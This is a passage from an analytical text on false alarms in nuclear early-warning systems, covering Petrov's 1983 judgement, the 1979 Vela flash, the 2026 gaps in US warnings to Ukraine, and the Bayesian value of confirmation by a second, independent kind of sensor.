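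A warning satellite can also stop providing useful data when its communication links are working but something has overwhelmed its detectors. On 18 October 1975, intense infrared light from the Soviet Union saturated the sensors of an American warning satellite for several hours, and more episodes followed in November. The trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported in December that the light was far stronger than a missile launch would produce, and Soviet lasers were suspected.

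The Pentagon concluded that the light came from fires along broken natural gas pipelines. This is plausible, since large gas fires are hot, bright and long-lasting. But the Pentagon did not publish the sensor data that could have confirmed or refuted this, and it had a diplomatic reason to prefer the harmless explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union had promised in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 not to interfere with the satellites they used to verify arms control, and they were holding further arms talks. The pipeline fires remain the official explanation, and no public evidence shows that the Soviet Union used a laser.

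Several measurements can distinguish a fire from a laser. A fire radiates in all directions and across a broad range of wavelengths, so a second satellite elsewhere should also detect it. A laser beam is narrow in both direction and wavelength, and may reach only the satellite it is aimed at. Photographs of the ground can then show whether there is a burnt pipeline at the source.

Operators today begin with the satellite's *sensor health data*, which cover its temperature, voltage and calibration. A drop in voltage before the image disappears suggests a failure on board. If the power is steady and one patch of the image is too bright, the cause is more likely to be outside the satellite. Operators also switch to backup circuits and check whether neighbouring satellites have the same problem. They use data from solar observatories and ground-based tracking to check whether a burst of radiation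 or an approaching object could be responsible.

On 23 May 1967, a solar flare interfered with American early-warning radars. The radar data alone could not show the cause, and officers at first suspected Soviet jamming, which they would have treated as an act of war. Strategic Air Command was preparing aircraft when NORAD passed on word of the flare, and this observation of the sun explained the interference.

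An attack can cut off a satellite's users without damaging the satellite. Thousands of users of the KA-SAT communications satellite lost their connections on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, because attackers had entered the ground network and disabled their modems. The satellite itself was working normally. Operators therefore have to find out which part of the system failed before they can ask who or what caused the failure.

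### Perimeter and the loss of contact

The Soviet Union is said to have made loss of contact a formal condition for nuclear retaliation. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, was a backup command system in case an attack killed the leadership in Moscow. Russia has not published the system's design, and most of what outsiders know comes from Western researchers such as Bruce Blair and from interviews with retired Soviet officers, including Valery Yarynich, who worked on nuclear communications.

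In the usual account, three conditions had to hold:

1. The leadership had activated the system in advance, presumably during a crisis.
2. Instruments measuring shocks, light and radiation had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system had lost contact with the General Staff and the political leadership.

Authority would then pass to a small crew in a protected bunker. If they decided to act, they would launch rockets that broadcast firing orders in flight to the surviving nuclear forces. Yarynich maintained that people made the last decision, although some popular accounts describe a fully automatic "dead hand". His version is better supported, but it comes from a participant and nobody outside Russia can check it.

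Silence served here mainly to test whether anyone was left to give orders, whereas in Nebraska in 1961 it was taken as evidence of an attack. That evidence now had to come from the explosion sensors. Requiring both silence and a sensor signal protects against a fault that only cuts the lines. The protection is weaker if one event can cut the lines and also trip the sensors, as may have happened on a small scale in the blackout of 1965. An accidental loss of contact would also cut the crew off from the people best placed to tell them that there was no war.

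### The missing warnings to Ukraine in October 2026

Ukraine relies on American satellites for early warning of Russian ballistic missiles. Shortly after 10 p.m. on 12 October 2026, Russia hit Kyiv with five missiles from the S-400, an air-defence system it also uses against ground targets, and sirens sounded only afterwards. According to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russian missiles slip through Kyiv's air defenses without warning* (2026), Washington had threatened to suspend intelligence sharing unless Ukraine stopped striking Russian energy sites. A senior Ukrainian official told the newspaper that the Americans claimed they "just didn't see" the launch.

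Other explanations followed. CBS News' *U.S. may have withheld warnings to Ukraine of Russian strikes* reports that American officials blamed "bad weather", but its Ukrainian sources did not believe them. On 19 October Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that US European Command had reported a software problem "a few nights ago". Kyiv had just been attacked again. The Kyiv Independent's *US reacts to Kyiv's claim it received no advance notice* reports that Ukraine's air force received no notice of the first wave, at about 11 p.m., but was notified of the second, at about 3 a.m. Rubio could not say what had happened that night. Fakti.bg's *Marco Rubio* reports that he denied any pause in sharing, and that Washington had not said whether the software was fixed.

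The warnings then resumed. President Volodymyr Zelensky credited talks with American officials, including a phone call with Rubio, according to NPR's *Zelenskyy says early warning system for Russian missile attacks resumes* (2026), an Associated Press report of 21 October. Rubio emphatically denied that the administration had changed its policy.

A technical failure is possible. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, told the Kyiv Independent that infrared satellites are extremely reliable but that dense, unusually high cloud can impair them. The warning could also have failed after detection. UA.News' *How do missile early-warning systems work* (2026) explains that passing a warning to another country is a separate task. From Kyiv, the failure would look the same whether it was caused by cloud, a software error, a broken link or an official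 who withheld the message.

On 12 October Sergey Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Zelensky, urged people not to jump to conclusions about the gap in American warnings, because Ukraine's partners had missed S-400 launches before. Later that week he told the BBC that the gap was probably deliberate, according to UA.News' *Flash explained what the problem remains with intelligence data from the U.S*. Warnings came before some attacks but not others, once with only a minute to spare, while other American intelligence kept arriving.

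That pattern fits a deliberate restriction, but it also fits an intermittent error in the software that sends alerts. The return of the warnings after a call to Rubio doesn't settle the question either, because a call could reverse an order or speed up a repair. The change in explanation from weather to software weakens the official account somewhat, because *Zelensky confirms ballistic missile early warning systems operational after skipped alerts* (Ivanyshyn, 2026) attributes the two explanations to different parts of the same government. Still, the two causes could have affected different nights.

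The Ukrainian case for intent has weak points too. One senior official argued that the weather had never caused such a gap before and was now being blamed three times in a row. But Beskrestnov recalled earlier missed warnings, and CBS News reported one earlier in 2026 that American officials had attributed to a shortage of resources during operations in the Middle East. The accounts also disagree about which attacks went unannounced. CBS News reported that the system was apparently working again by 3 a.m. on 14 October, while Ukraine's air force spokesman listed an attack that night among those that came without warning.

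The threat to cut off intelligence matters most because it made a political decision to withhold warnings plausible before any went missing, much as a crisis raises the base rate of attack. RBC-Ukraine's *Разведданные из США есть, проблема только в предупреждении о воздушной тревоге* cites a Washington Post report that the threats had also caused confusion over intelligence sharing. Officers unsure of what they could pass on might have delayed a warning without being ordered to withhold it.

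The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these explanations. Time-stamped logs from the satellite ground station, the American office that releases alerts and the Ukrainian receiver would show where each warning stopped. If they showed that a finished alert had waited at the American office, that would rule out weather.

### Making silence easier to interpret

The simplest engineering remedy is a regular "I am working" signal, or *heartbeat*. If a sensor sends one every second and the receiver reports a fault after three misses, the staff learn of a dead line within seconds, usually on a quiet day when they have time to telephone. The signal has to come from the detecting equipment itself, because a modem can keep sending a normal signal after the sensor behind it has failed. Each signal should also carry a new number, so that the receiver can detect a stuck transmitter repeating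 an old message.

NORAD's filler messages of 1980 were heartbeats too, though their format was dangerous. A heartbeat on Ukraine's feed would show Kyiv, before a launch, whether the link was working, but it could not show whether someone was holding back alerts.

Physically separate routes make it less likely that one failure will cut off all communication. They need different buildings and power supplies, and preferably different media, such as a buried cable and a radio link. Operators also have to recheck the routes periodically, because a telephone company can move two circuits into the same cable without the customer noticing. Routes that officers wrongly believe are separate may be worse than a single line, because the officers will take a total loss of contact as proof of an attack.

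Devices should also report their own failure in a form that nobody can confuse with a detection. Suppose a sensor sends 00 for "working", 01 for "failed" and 11 for "explosion". One wrong digit can turn a report of a failure into a report of an explosion. If the codes are 000000, 000111 and 111000 instead, one or two wrong digits produce a pattern with no assigned meaning, which the display can mark as unreadable. As with NORAD's cyclic check, this doesn't help if the error occurs before the message is encoded.

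A warning system needs a separate message for loss of power. Many electricity meters store enough energy to send a last signal when the supply fails. A bomb detector with this feature could have reported "power lost" in November 1965 before it stopped transmitting, although its circuits would still have had to keep that message distinct from the one for a flash.

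## Sensor readings that look like a launch or a nuclear explosion

The bomb detectors that turned red in 1965 did so because of errors in their own circuits. In other false alarms, the sensor responded to real light or a real echo. A failed pixel needs repair, but if a detector measured sunlight correctly, the system needs a better description of a missile instead of a new detector. A recording can also contain both a real signal and an artefact, and people may argue for decades over which is which.

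### The moon and a falling rocket

On 5 October 1960, a new BMEWS radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large missile attack. The radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway. In the usual account, which comes mostly from later retellings, NORAD's officers doubted the report partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting.

A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. Suppose it sends a pulse every 40 milliseconds. An echo from a missile 1,000 km away returns well before the next pulse. An echo from the moon, about 385,000 km away, takes 2.57 seconds, during which the radar sends 64 more pulses. A computer that matches every echo to the latest pulse will place the moon about 1,270 km away. Varying the interval reveals the error. With a pulse every 41 milliseconds, the moon's apparent distance jumps to nearly 4,000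 km, while the missile's stays the same. The echo at Thule came from a real object, but the radar's processing gave it a false distance.

On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, which was used to detect submarine-launched missiles over the Pacific, picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. The object's path was difficult to predict, and the system reported a launch and an impact point.

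Once its motor stops, a missile coasts under gravity just as a satellite does. A computer tells them apart by extending the measured path to see whether it meets the ground. A small measurement error can make an object in low orbit look like a missile. If a rocket body is circling at a height of 160 km and the radar measures its speed as 1% too low, the computed path will pass about 95 km below the Earth's surface on the far side of the planet. NORAD's catalogue of orbiting objects helps to catch such mistakes, but an object about to fall is especially hard to match because drag from the upper atmosphere lowers its orbit and makes it arrive earlier than predicted.

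### Sunlight and the Oko satellites

The Soviet Union's first warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), could not pick out a missile against the Earth's surface, so they looked across the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would appear against black space. Pavel Podvig's *Russian Early-Warning System* describes their long, narrow orbits, which climbed to about 39,700 km and dropped to about 600 km. Each satellite circled the Earth twice a day and could watch the American missile fields for about six hours a day. To see a missile against space, a satellite had to be less than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from the point where the missile's motor burned out. Continuous coverage required at least four satellites, and the full system had nine.

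*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives a lower orbit, between 1,200 and 32,000 km. A satellite in that orbit would circle the Earth in under ten hours, but the paper also gives a 12-hour period, so the higher figures are probably right.

The sideways view also helped to screen out sunlight reflected from low cloud. Water vapour and carbon dioxide in the air absorb infrared light at certain wavelengths at which a missile's exhaust shines brightly. Forden and his co-authors believe that Oko used one of these bands, around 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. The reflected sunlight would have to pass through so much air that little of it would reach the satellite. The air also delayed detection, because it hid the missile until it had climbed to 10–15 km in the shorter band, or 30–40 km in the longer one.

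Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, the system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Forden and colleagues suggest that sunlight had reflected off high clouds above Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Clouds that high lie above most of the air that would absorb the light. The researchers argue that near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. Different clouds would have caught the light in turn, producing one apparent launch after another.

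They call this a guess, and it is hard to reconcile with the reported time. Shortly after midnight in Moscow was early afternoon in Montana, when the late-September sun is about 40 degrees above the southern horizon. The satellite was low in the northern sky. If the time is right, the sun, Montana and the satellite could not have been in a straight line, and a level cloud layer acting as a mirror would have reflected the light well above the satellite. Sunlight could still have scattered towards the satellite less directly.

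Podvig's history attributes the alarm to software that could not handle reflections of the sun properly. This fits the cloud explanation, in which the light was real and the computer misclassified it. But the signal could also have been an artefact, because sunlight can scatter inside a telescope and form a false spot on the detector. Nobody outside Russia can rule this out without the sensor data.

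In 1984 the Soviet Union began keeping a backup satellite over the Atlantic, where it saw the missile fields from a different angle. Forden and his co-authors consider this consistent with their explanation, but it is weak evidence because the Soviet Union had already registered that orbital position in 1981, two years before the alarm.

### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

Petrov was the duty officer that night and commanded the bunker that received the satellites' data. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he remembered being in shock for 15 seconds, and he judged the report false in less than five minutes. An alert had already gone automatically to the general staff.

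Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that Petrov judged the warning false mainly because it showed only five missiles. He expected an American attack to begin with a barrage, and five missiles could not have crippled the Soviet Union. His reasoning depended on what he expected the Americans to do, so it applied whether the cause was a reflection, a broken detector or stray test data. The same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack that opened with a few missiles aimed at radars or command posts.

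He also distrusted the satellites, with good reason. According to Podvig, only seven of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days, and software problems continued after the system entered service. An alarm is weaker evidence of an attack when it comes from equipment that often goes wrong, even if the alarm has a high confidence rating.

The third reason usually given is that ground radars showed nothing. This can't have influenced his decision much, because a missile from Montana would take about half an hour to arrive and the radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning. They would have shown nothing in the first five minutes of a real attack either. His judgement was confirmed when the radars still showed nothing later, but gaps in the radar network meant that the Soviet Union could not always rely on such confirmation (Podvig, 1994).

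Better evidence may have been available in the bunker. The satellites had smaller telescopes that sent operators an auxiliary wide-angle picture. In some interviews Petrov said the operators' failure to see any launches helped him decide, while in others he said he was forbidden to use their information. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile Russian account, treats such differences as signs of embellishment. The differences make it hard to know how much the pictures influenced his decision.

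Accounts disagree about what Petrov did. Forden and his co-authors write that he took no action, but Petrov told the news agency TASS that he called the command after two minutes to say the alarm was false. Petrov's account is more believable, since his superiors had received the automatic alert and wanted an explanation.

It is doubtful that Petrov prevented a war. *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983* (2022), a post by Podvig on his research site, Russian strategic nuclear forces, argues that the Soviet Union would not have launched on a satellite alarm alone. At least three levels of command stood above Petrov's bunker. If all of them had believed the alarm, the leadership might have issued a preliminary command that readied the forces, but Soviet doctrine was to launch missiles only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Nobody can be certain that frightened leaders would have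 followed that doctrine. Podvig still praises Petrov for contradicting a computer whose designers were proud of removing human judgement from the assessment.

### The double flash of 22 September 1979

At 00:53 UTC on 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded two pulses of light from somewhere over the South Atlantic or the Indian Ocean. The United States had built the Vela satellites to detect nuclear tests that broke the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Vela 6911 carried two optical sensors, called bhangmeters, about 30 cm apart. Each had a silicon detector and started recording when light was bright enough and had brightened fast enough.

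A nuclear explosion in the air produces two pulses because the fireball hides its own interior for a time. Wright and De Geer, in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, explain the sequence:

1. Within a millionth of a second, the bomb's material reaches about 10 million degrees. Its X-rays heat the surrounding air and create a fireball.
2. The fireball brightens as it grows, then dims as its surface cools. The shock front at its edge is now opaque and blocks light from the hotter gas inside.
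3. As the shock front expands and cools further, it becomes transparent. Light from the interior escapes, and the brightness rises to a second peak at a temperature of about 6,000 degrees.

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces two pulses of light. The second lasts about 100 times as long as the first and carries 99% of the energy. Lightning and other natural events may match the brightness or the timing of this pattern, but not both. The timing also indicates the size of the explosion, since a larger fireball takes longer to go through the same stages. The Vela 6911 satellite recorded a flash with a dip between the pulses at about 5 milliseconds and a second peak at about 53. Models of the event put the yield at one or two kilotons, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's.

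### Two sensors that disagreed

An explosion 110,000 km away lights both bhangmeters equally. One was more sensitive than the other, but their readings should keep a fixed relation. If they read 20 and 10 at one moment, the second should read 10 whenever the first returns to 20. Plotting one reading against the other should therefore give a single narrow curve.

During the first pulse, the readings followed the curve that Vela 6911 had recorded for 12 earlier explosions. During the second, they deviated from that curve because the more sensitive sensor read too high relative to the other. An object close to the satellite could explain this, since two sensors 30 cm apart would have different views of it.

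President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked eight scientists led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to assess the signal. The Ruina panel proposed that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked loose particles that reflected sunlight into the sensors. The first few fast particles would have produced the short pulse, and a slower cloud of debris the long one. In 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, but did not rule one out. One member said the panel began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of an explosion and ended at 4 to 1 against. In Bayesian terms, that shift means the panel treated what it learned as favouring another cause by 16 to 1.

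The panel also pointed to earlier unexplained signals from the Vela satellites. Lightning and cosmic rays had triggered the satellites hundreds of thousands of times, but there were also signals that analysts could not identify. These were known as the "zoo" and numbered from about 70 to several hundred, depending on who counted and how. The panel thought the 1979 flash was probably another of them. As support, it cited the space probe Pioneer 10, whose optical dust detector had triggered about 100 times as often as its impact detector. Debris from small impacts elsewhere on the probe might have caused the extra triggers, but nobody had explained the Pioneer data either.

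### Wright and De Geer's reply

Wright and De Geer reopened the case in 2017, using reports the government had since declassified. They argue that the 1979 flash doesn't belong with the "zoo" signals, the flashes of unknown origin that Vela satellites had recorded. In both sensors, the 1979 flash had a first pulse like that of a known nuclear explosion, which no zoo signal had. Few zoo signals had two separate pulses, and none lasted longer than about 300 milliseconds, while the 1979 signal lasted 380.

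They overstate this case in one calculation. Of 83 zoo signals recorded over 22.8 sensor-years, they count 39 below a certain brightness and three longer than 100 milliseconds. If the two properties are independent, the chance that a zoo signal has both is 39/83 × 3/83, or about 1.7%. That is about once in 59 zoo events, or 16 sensor-years, but they conclude that it is about once in 5,000 events, or nearly 1,400 sensor-years. Brightness and duration alone do little to distinguish the flash from a zoo event. The shape of the first pulse and its close match in both sensors are much stronger evidence.

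Their objection to the debris explanation starts with the satellite's shape. It had 26 faces, 24 of them covered with solar panels, and only a hit on one of the six solar panels next to the sensors could have sent debris promptly into their view. When a fast particle hits a brittle panel, up to 90% of the ejected material flies straight out from the surface, which here means away from the sensors. Distance is another problem, because the debris had to be more than 1.5 metres away during the first pulse, or the two sensors would have disagreed then as well. A 1980 study had already found only contrived ways to reproduce the signal with one or two reflecting objects. Neither that study nor the panel modelled a whole cloud of debris, so nobody has fully tested the panel's preferred version.

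Wright and De Geer attribute the mismatch to an artefact. The sensors normally subtracted background light, such as sunlight reflected from the Earth, but stopped doing so when they triggered. From then on, they recorded both the flash and any change in the background as the satellite turned. In known explosions, the effect usually became visible after about 100 milliseconds. Tests of Vela 6911 after the event showed it starting at 10–20 milliseconds, and in one case at 2 milliseconds. The effect was also usually larger in the more sensitive sensor, the one that read too high.

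The panel had thought background light an unlikely cause. But its comparison with earlier explosions left out the part of each recording after the background began to interfere, so it could not show how large the resulting mismatch might be. The comparison also relied on recordings made at least seven years before the 1979 flash, when the satellite was newer. From July 1972 to March 1978, a memory fault had erased the second half of every recording, roughly everything after 30 milliseconds, and the only confirmed explosion between the repair and the flash was too faint to trigger the less sensitive sensor.

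On this view, the second pulse combined the signal from a real explosion with an instrument artefact. This is plausible, but nobody has published a corrected recording in which the mismatch disappears. The satellite's background behaviour varied from test to test, and no measurement shows what it was at the moment of the flash.

### What remains disputed about the flash

Two other working Vela satellites and two infrared warning satellites with bhangmeters did not record the flash of 22 September 1979, but it may have been outside their view or under thick cloud. Burr and Cohen (2016) write in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* that air-sampling flights found no fallout and that a report of radioactive rain in New Zealand was a false alarm. However, the US Naval Research Laboratory concluded that underwater sound recorded that day pointed to a nuclear test near the Prince Edward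 Islands. Its report is still not public, so outside experts can't check the analysis. Wright and De Geer also cite radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep slaughtered that autumn, which they take as evidence of fresh fallout.

Scientists who saw the early data changed their minds or disagreed. In October 1979, a CIA-sponsored panel found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who later joined the Ruina panel, wrote that month that he would bet 2 to 1 on a nuclear test. He then signed the Ruina panel's opposite conclusion, and Burr and Cohen say nobody knows exactly why.

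People had political reasons to distrust the panel. Many suspected an Israeli test, perhaps with South African help, and confirming one would have damaged the peace treaty that Carter had just brokered between Israel and Egypt. A senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency called the panel's report a whitewash. But the mismatch between the sensors was real, and the panel's conclusion could still have been correct even though it was politically convenient.

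The nuclear explanation also has a problem, the slow rise of the first pulse. Computer models can reproduce it if about eight tonnes of material surrounded the bomb, as might happen on a barge, but they treat the material as if it behaved like air. In another calculation, 100 tonnes of sea water around a one-kiloton explosion removed the first pulse entirely.

A nuclear test now seems more likely than a meteoroid, mainly because both sensors recorded a convincing first pulse and the debris explanation fits the satellite poorly. But other possible artefacts remain poorly understood. Laboratory teams at Sandia and the US Air Force fired tiny particles at bhangmeter sunshades and produced flashes that resembled some zoo signals. A hit inside one sunshade should not trigger the sensor in the other, but operators of similar satellites had seen two of three sensors respond together.

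### Artefacts of detectors in orbit

An infrared warning satellite has many more detector elements than a bhangmeter, and its detectors can fail in more ways. Cosmic rays and protons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field pass through the detector and release electric charge, which the electronics register as light. A particle that strikes head-on leaves a bright dot, while one that crosses at an angle leaves a streak, which may resemble a moving object. A particle can also displace atoms in the detector's crystal. The damaged element leaks current even in darkness and becomes a *hot pixel*. Some hot pixels stay bright, but others switch between bright and dark at random, and these are much harder to map.

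Stray light enters the telescope from outside its field of view, scatters off the walls, baffles or mirrors, and produces a spot or glow in a part of the image where there is no source. Ageing makes all of these problems worse, because radiation damage accumulates, the mirrors collect contamination, and a worn cooler lets the detector warm up, which raises the leakage current. On Vela 6911, vibration from worn bearings in the wheels that kept the satellite pointed may have disturbed the background readings.

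| Artefact | How it appears | What usually gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Particle hit | A dot or streak in one frame | It has gone in the next frame |
| Hot pixel | One element stays bright or flickers | It keeps the same position on the detector |
| Stray light | A glow, arc or false spot | It changes with the angle of the sun |
| Ageing | A rising background or falling sensitivity | Readings of a known light source drift |

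Calibration can miss a fault caused by ageing. Laser tests showed Vela 6911's sensors working normally, but the laser pulse had a single peak and lasted about a millisecond, so it could not imitate a double flash lasting hundreds of milliseconds.

### Checking several frames and plausible motion

The simplest filter requires a signal to persist. Suppose that a detector has a million pixels, that it takes a frame every ten seconds, and that each pixel has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a random hit in any frame. It will record about ten false detections per frame, or 86,400 a day. Now suppose that the system accepts a detection only if the same pixel or one of its eight neighbours is also bright in the next frame, and again in the frame after that. The number of false detections per frame falls to:

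10 × (9 ÷ 100,000)² ≈ 0.00000008

That is about one every four years. The filter delays a real warning by 20 seconds, and it doesn't work against a hot pixel, which is bright in every frame.

Checking whether a signal moves as a missile would rules out most hot pixels and many natural sources. The American warning satellites that Forden and colleagues describe swept a line of about 6,000 detectors across the Earth every ten seconds. Each satellite removed the slowly varying background and sent everything above a threshold to the ground. Computers there compared each patch, about a kilometre across, with readings taken ten seconds earlier and later. A missile usually moved to another patch between readings, while most false signals hardly moved.

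Apparent motion can also mislead. If the satellite's pointing drifts, a hot pixel will seem to move across the ground. A row of clouds that catch the sun one after another can look like a moving source. Stricter rules on speed and direction would reject more of these false signals, but could also reject a missile that flies in an unexpected way. Engineers have also trained classifiers to recognise artefacts from examples.

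### How often two detectors agree by chance

Another filter accepts a signal only when two detectors trigger at nearly the same time. Random triggers will sometimes coincide, at a rate of:

chance agreements per hour = 2 × window × rate A × rate B

Suppose two detectors, A and B, each trigger at random 10 times an hour, and the system counts a trigger from each as one event if they are no more than a second apart. B must then trigger within the two-second interval that runs from one second before A's trigger to one second after it. B triggers 10 times in 3,600 seconds, so the chance of this is about 1 in 180 for each of A's triggers. Since A triggers 10 times an hour, there are about 10/180 chance matches an hour, or one every 18 hours.

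Narrowing the window to a tenth of a second would reduce the rate to one every seven and a half days. Keeping the one-second window but requiring a third such detector to trigger within a second of detector A would reduce it to one every 135 days. A narrow window works only if the clocks are accurate and the detectors receive the real signal at nearly the same time.

If a solar storm makes both detectors trigger ten times as often, the formula gives 100 times as many chance agreements, or about one every 11 minutes. A filter that operators tested in quiet conditions may therefore fail when a disturbance makes the detectors trigger more often.

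All of these figures are valid only if the detectors trigger independently. The two sensors on Vela 6911 shared a power supply and received the same sunlight, and a single impact on the satellite could in principle have triggered both. The fact that they triggered together was therefore weak evidence of an explosion, and the panel was right to compare the brightness of the two recordings as well. Oko's designers made errors less likely to coincide by having several satellites watch the same missile fields from different positions, since the sun was unlikely to blind them all at once. Sensors that use different physics, such as infrared and radar, share even fewer causes of error.

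### Defects that may appear only in orbit

Engineers can test a detector on the ground with lamps, lasers and particle beams, but some faults emerge only in space. In an unreleased review dated 16 January 2026, the US Space Force warned of a "high probability" that mission-critical defects in a new network of missile-warning satellites would be discovered only after the satellites were in orbit, with possible cascading failures and extensive rework. Stephen Purdy, then the acting head of space acquisition for the Air Force, signed the review, which Bloomberg described in a report carried by The Straits Times as *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*.

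According to the review, the causes were late hardware, problems integrating software, and a buying strategy that put delivery ahead of assured performance. At the time of the report, 42 of the planned 154 satellites were in orbit. The Space Development Agency, which runs the programme, had paused launches in 2025, partly to apply lessons from the first ones, and planned to resume in the summer of 2026. The review also described the programme as revolutionary and said the contractors were addressing the causes of poor performance.

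The Straits Times does not say what the defects might be. They could leave a satellite unable to detect a launch, cut its communications or produce false detections. With many satellites, operators can compare overlapping views and isolate one that behaves oddly. But if several satellites carry the same faulty part or software, they may all fail in the same way, and the coincidence formula will badly underestimate how often they produce matching false detections. Buying from several manufacturers reduces that risk, unless they all get the faulty part from the same supplier.

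## Checking a doubtful alarm with a second sensor and a human judgement

Satellites with the same faulty part may all report the same non-existent missile, so agreement between them proves little. American officers instead check for agreement between sensors that use different physics. Under *two-phenomenon confirmation* (in US usage, dual phenomenology), they believe an attack is real only when both an infrared satellite and a radar have detected it. Hart and Goldwater called this a fundamental and critical design feature because it let officers cross-check ambiguous data.

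Few ordinary errors affect both an infrared satellite and a ground-based radar. Sunlight on a high cloud can cause a false alarm from the satellite, but the cloud doesn't produce a missile's radar echo. A faulty detector element on the satellite has no effect on a radar in Greenland.

However, both sensors can correctly detect a rocket that is harmless. In 1995 Russia's warning system picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that at first looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no other false alarm that had led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. A second sensor could only have confirmed that the rocket was there. To recognise it as harmless, the Russians needed to know its path or the advance notice that Norway had sent.

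Coverage by two kinds of sensor also has gaps. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. The command may have replaced the instruction since then. It rated its infrared and radar systems separately, and gave each a green rating if it covered at least 75% of the threat area. Two systems that each cover 75% may overlap on only half of the area, because their gaps can fall in different places. The command also asked for "stereo" coverage, in which two infrared sensors view a missile from different angles. This locates the missile better, but both sensors depend on the same physics.

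### What a second sensor adds

The earlier example assumed one attack in 10 million hours. Its single sensor detected 99% of attacks and raised a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 hours without one, so an alarm meant a real attack with a probability of only about 0.1%. Now add a second sensor with the same performance, and count only the hours in which both raise an alarm. If an error in one sensor makes an error in the other no more likely, the probabilities multiply:

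P(both alarm | attack) = 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801

P(both alarm | no attack) = 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

Bayes' rule then gives:

P(attack | both alarm) = (0.9801 × 0.0000001) ÷ (0.9801 × 0.0000001 + 0.00000001 × 0.9999999) ≈ 0.91

If the second sensor also detects an attack, the probability that the attack is real rises from about 0.1% to about 91%. But requiring both sensors to agree raises the share of attacks missed from 1% to almost 2%.

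This result depends heavily on independence. Suppose that 1% of each sensor's false alarms come from a common-cause failure, such as a software error in a computer that handles data from both. The calculation now has two parts:

Shared false alarms: 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001 per hour

Chance matches among the rest: 0.000099 × 0.000099 ≈ 0.00000001 per hour

Together they come to about 0.00000101 per hour, a hundred times the previous figure:

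P(attack | both alarm) = 0.000000098 ÷ (0.000000098 + 0.00000101) ≈ 0.09

So the probability of a real attack falls to about 9%, even though 99% of each sensor's false alarms are still independent. Almost every false alarm that both sensors raise together now comes from the shared cause.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | How often both sensors raise a false alarm together | Probability that a joint alarm is real |
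|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 11,400 years | 91% |
| 0.1% | Once in 1,040 years | 47% |
| 1% | Once in 113 years | 9% |
| 10% | Once in 11 years | 1% |

A third sensor would not help if the shared cause affected it too. The probability would stay at about 9%, because the third sensor would remove only false alarms that match by chance, and these were already negligible. Finding the computer, power supply or software that the sensors share, and separating it, would help far more.

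Nobody has published the share of common-cause errors in a real warning system. Two of the four serious alerts in 1979 and 1980 began in computers downstream of the sensors, so there is little reason to assume that the share is tiny. In both cases, officers still had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. They would not have had that protection if they had seen only the computers' final output.

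The 2011 instruction also has examples of shared equipment. According to Hayes, one control station in Colorado processed satellite data both for strategic warning and for the separate network that warns troops of shorter-range missiles. The system also sent each sensor message by a fast route and by a slower one built to survive an attack. The receiving centre had to delete the second copy because one detection could otherwise be mistaken for two.

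### When a computer merges the two sensors

China has both infrared warning satellites and large radars, so it has the equipment to check an alarm from one kind of sensor against the other. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) argues that China probably doesn't require this check before a nuclear launch. Chinese military researchers have concentrated on *data fusion*, in which a computer, often using machine learning, combines measurements from many sensors into a single assessment.

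Fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep working when a sensor fails and reach a verdict sooner. But if a satellite gives a missile a score of 0.99, a radar gives it 0.40 and the computer reports only a combined 0.90, the officer can't tell that the radar's score was low. The fusion program is also a possible common cause of failure, since an error in it affects the verdict even when the sensors work well. Showing the separate scores beside the combined one would let the officer see when the sensors disagree and keep most of the benefits of fusion.

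The evidence about China is indirect. Richter and Tom rely on published military writings, which contain many technical proposals for suppressing false alarms and few political or procedural ones. They also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence, which found that the writers worried mainly about missing an attack. But a government could keep a strict confirmation rule secret. Richter and Tom acknowledge that they can't judge the matter with high confidence.

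Attacks by bombers and cruise missiles are harder for every country to confirm. These weapons give off much less heat than a ballistic missile, so a satellite may never make the first detection.

### When there is no time for the second sensor

A second sensor is useful only if its data arrives before leaders have to decide. Military planners distinguish two ways of launching before enemy missiles land. Under *launch on warning*, leaders may act on data from one kind of sensor, either infrared or radar. Under *launch under attack*, they need data from both kinds. In each case, the *decision time* is the time between the arrival of that data and the last moment an order could still reach the forces.

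Barrett and colleagues give best guesses of the decision time, taken from a 1986 study by Michael Wallace and two co-authors:

| Country receiving the report | Missiles reported | With one kind of sensor | With both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Land-based | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| United States | Submarine-launched | 3 minutes | Almost none |
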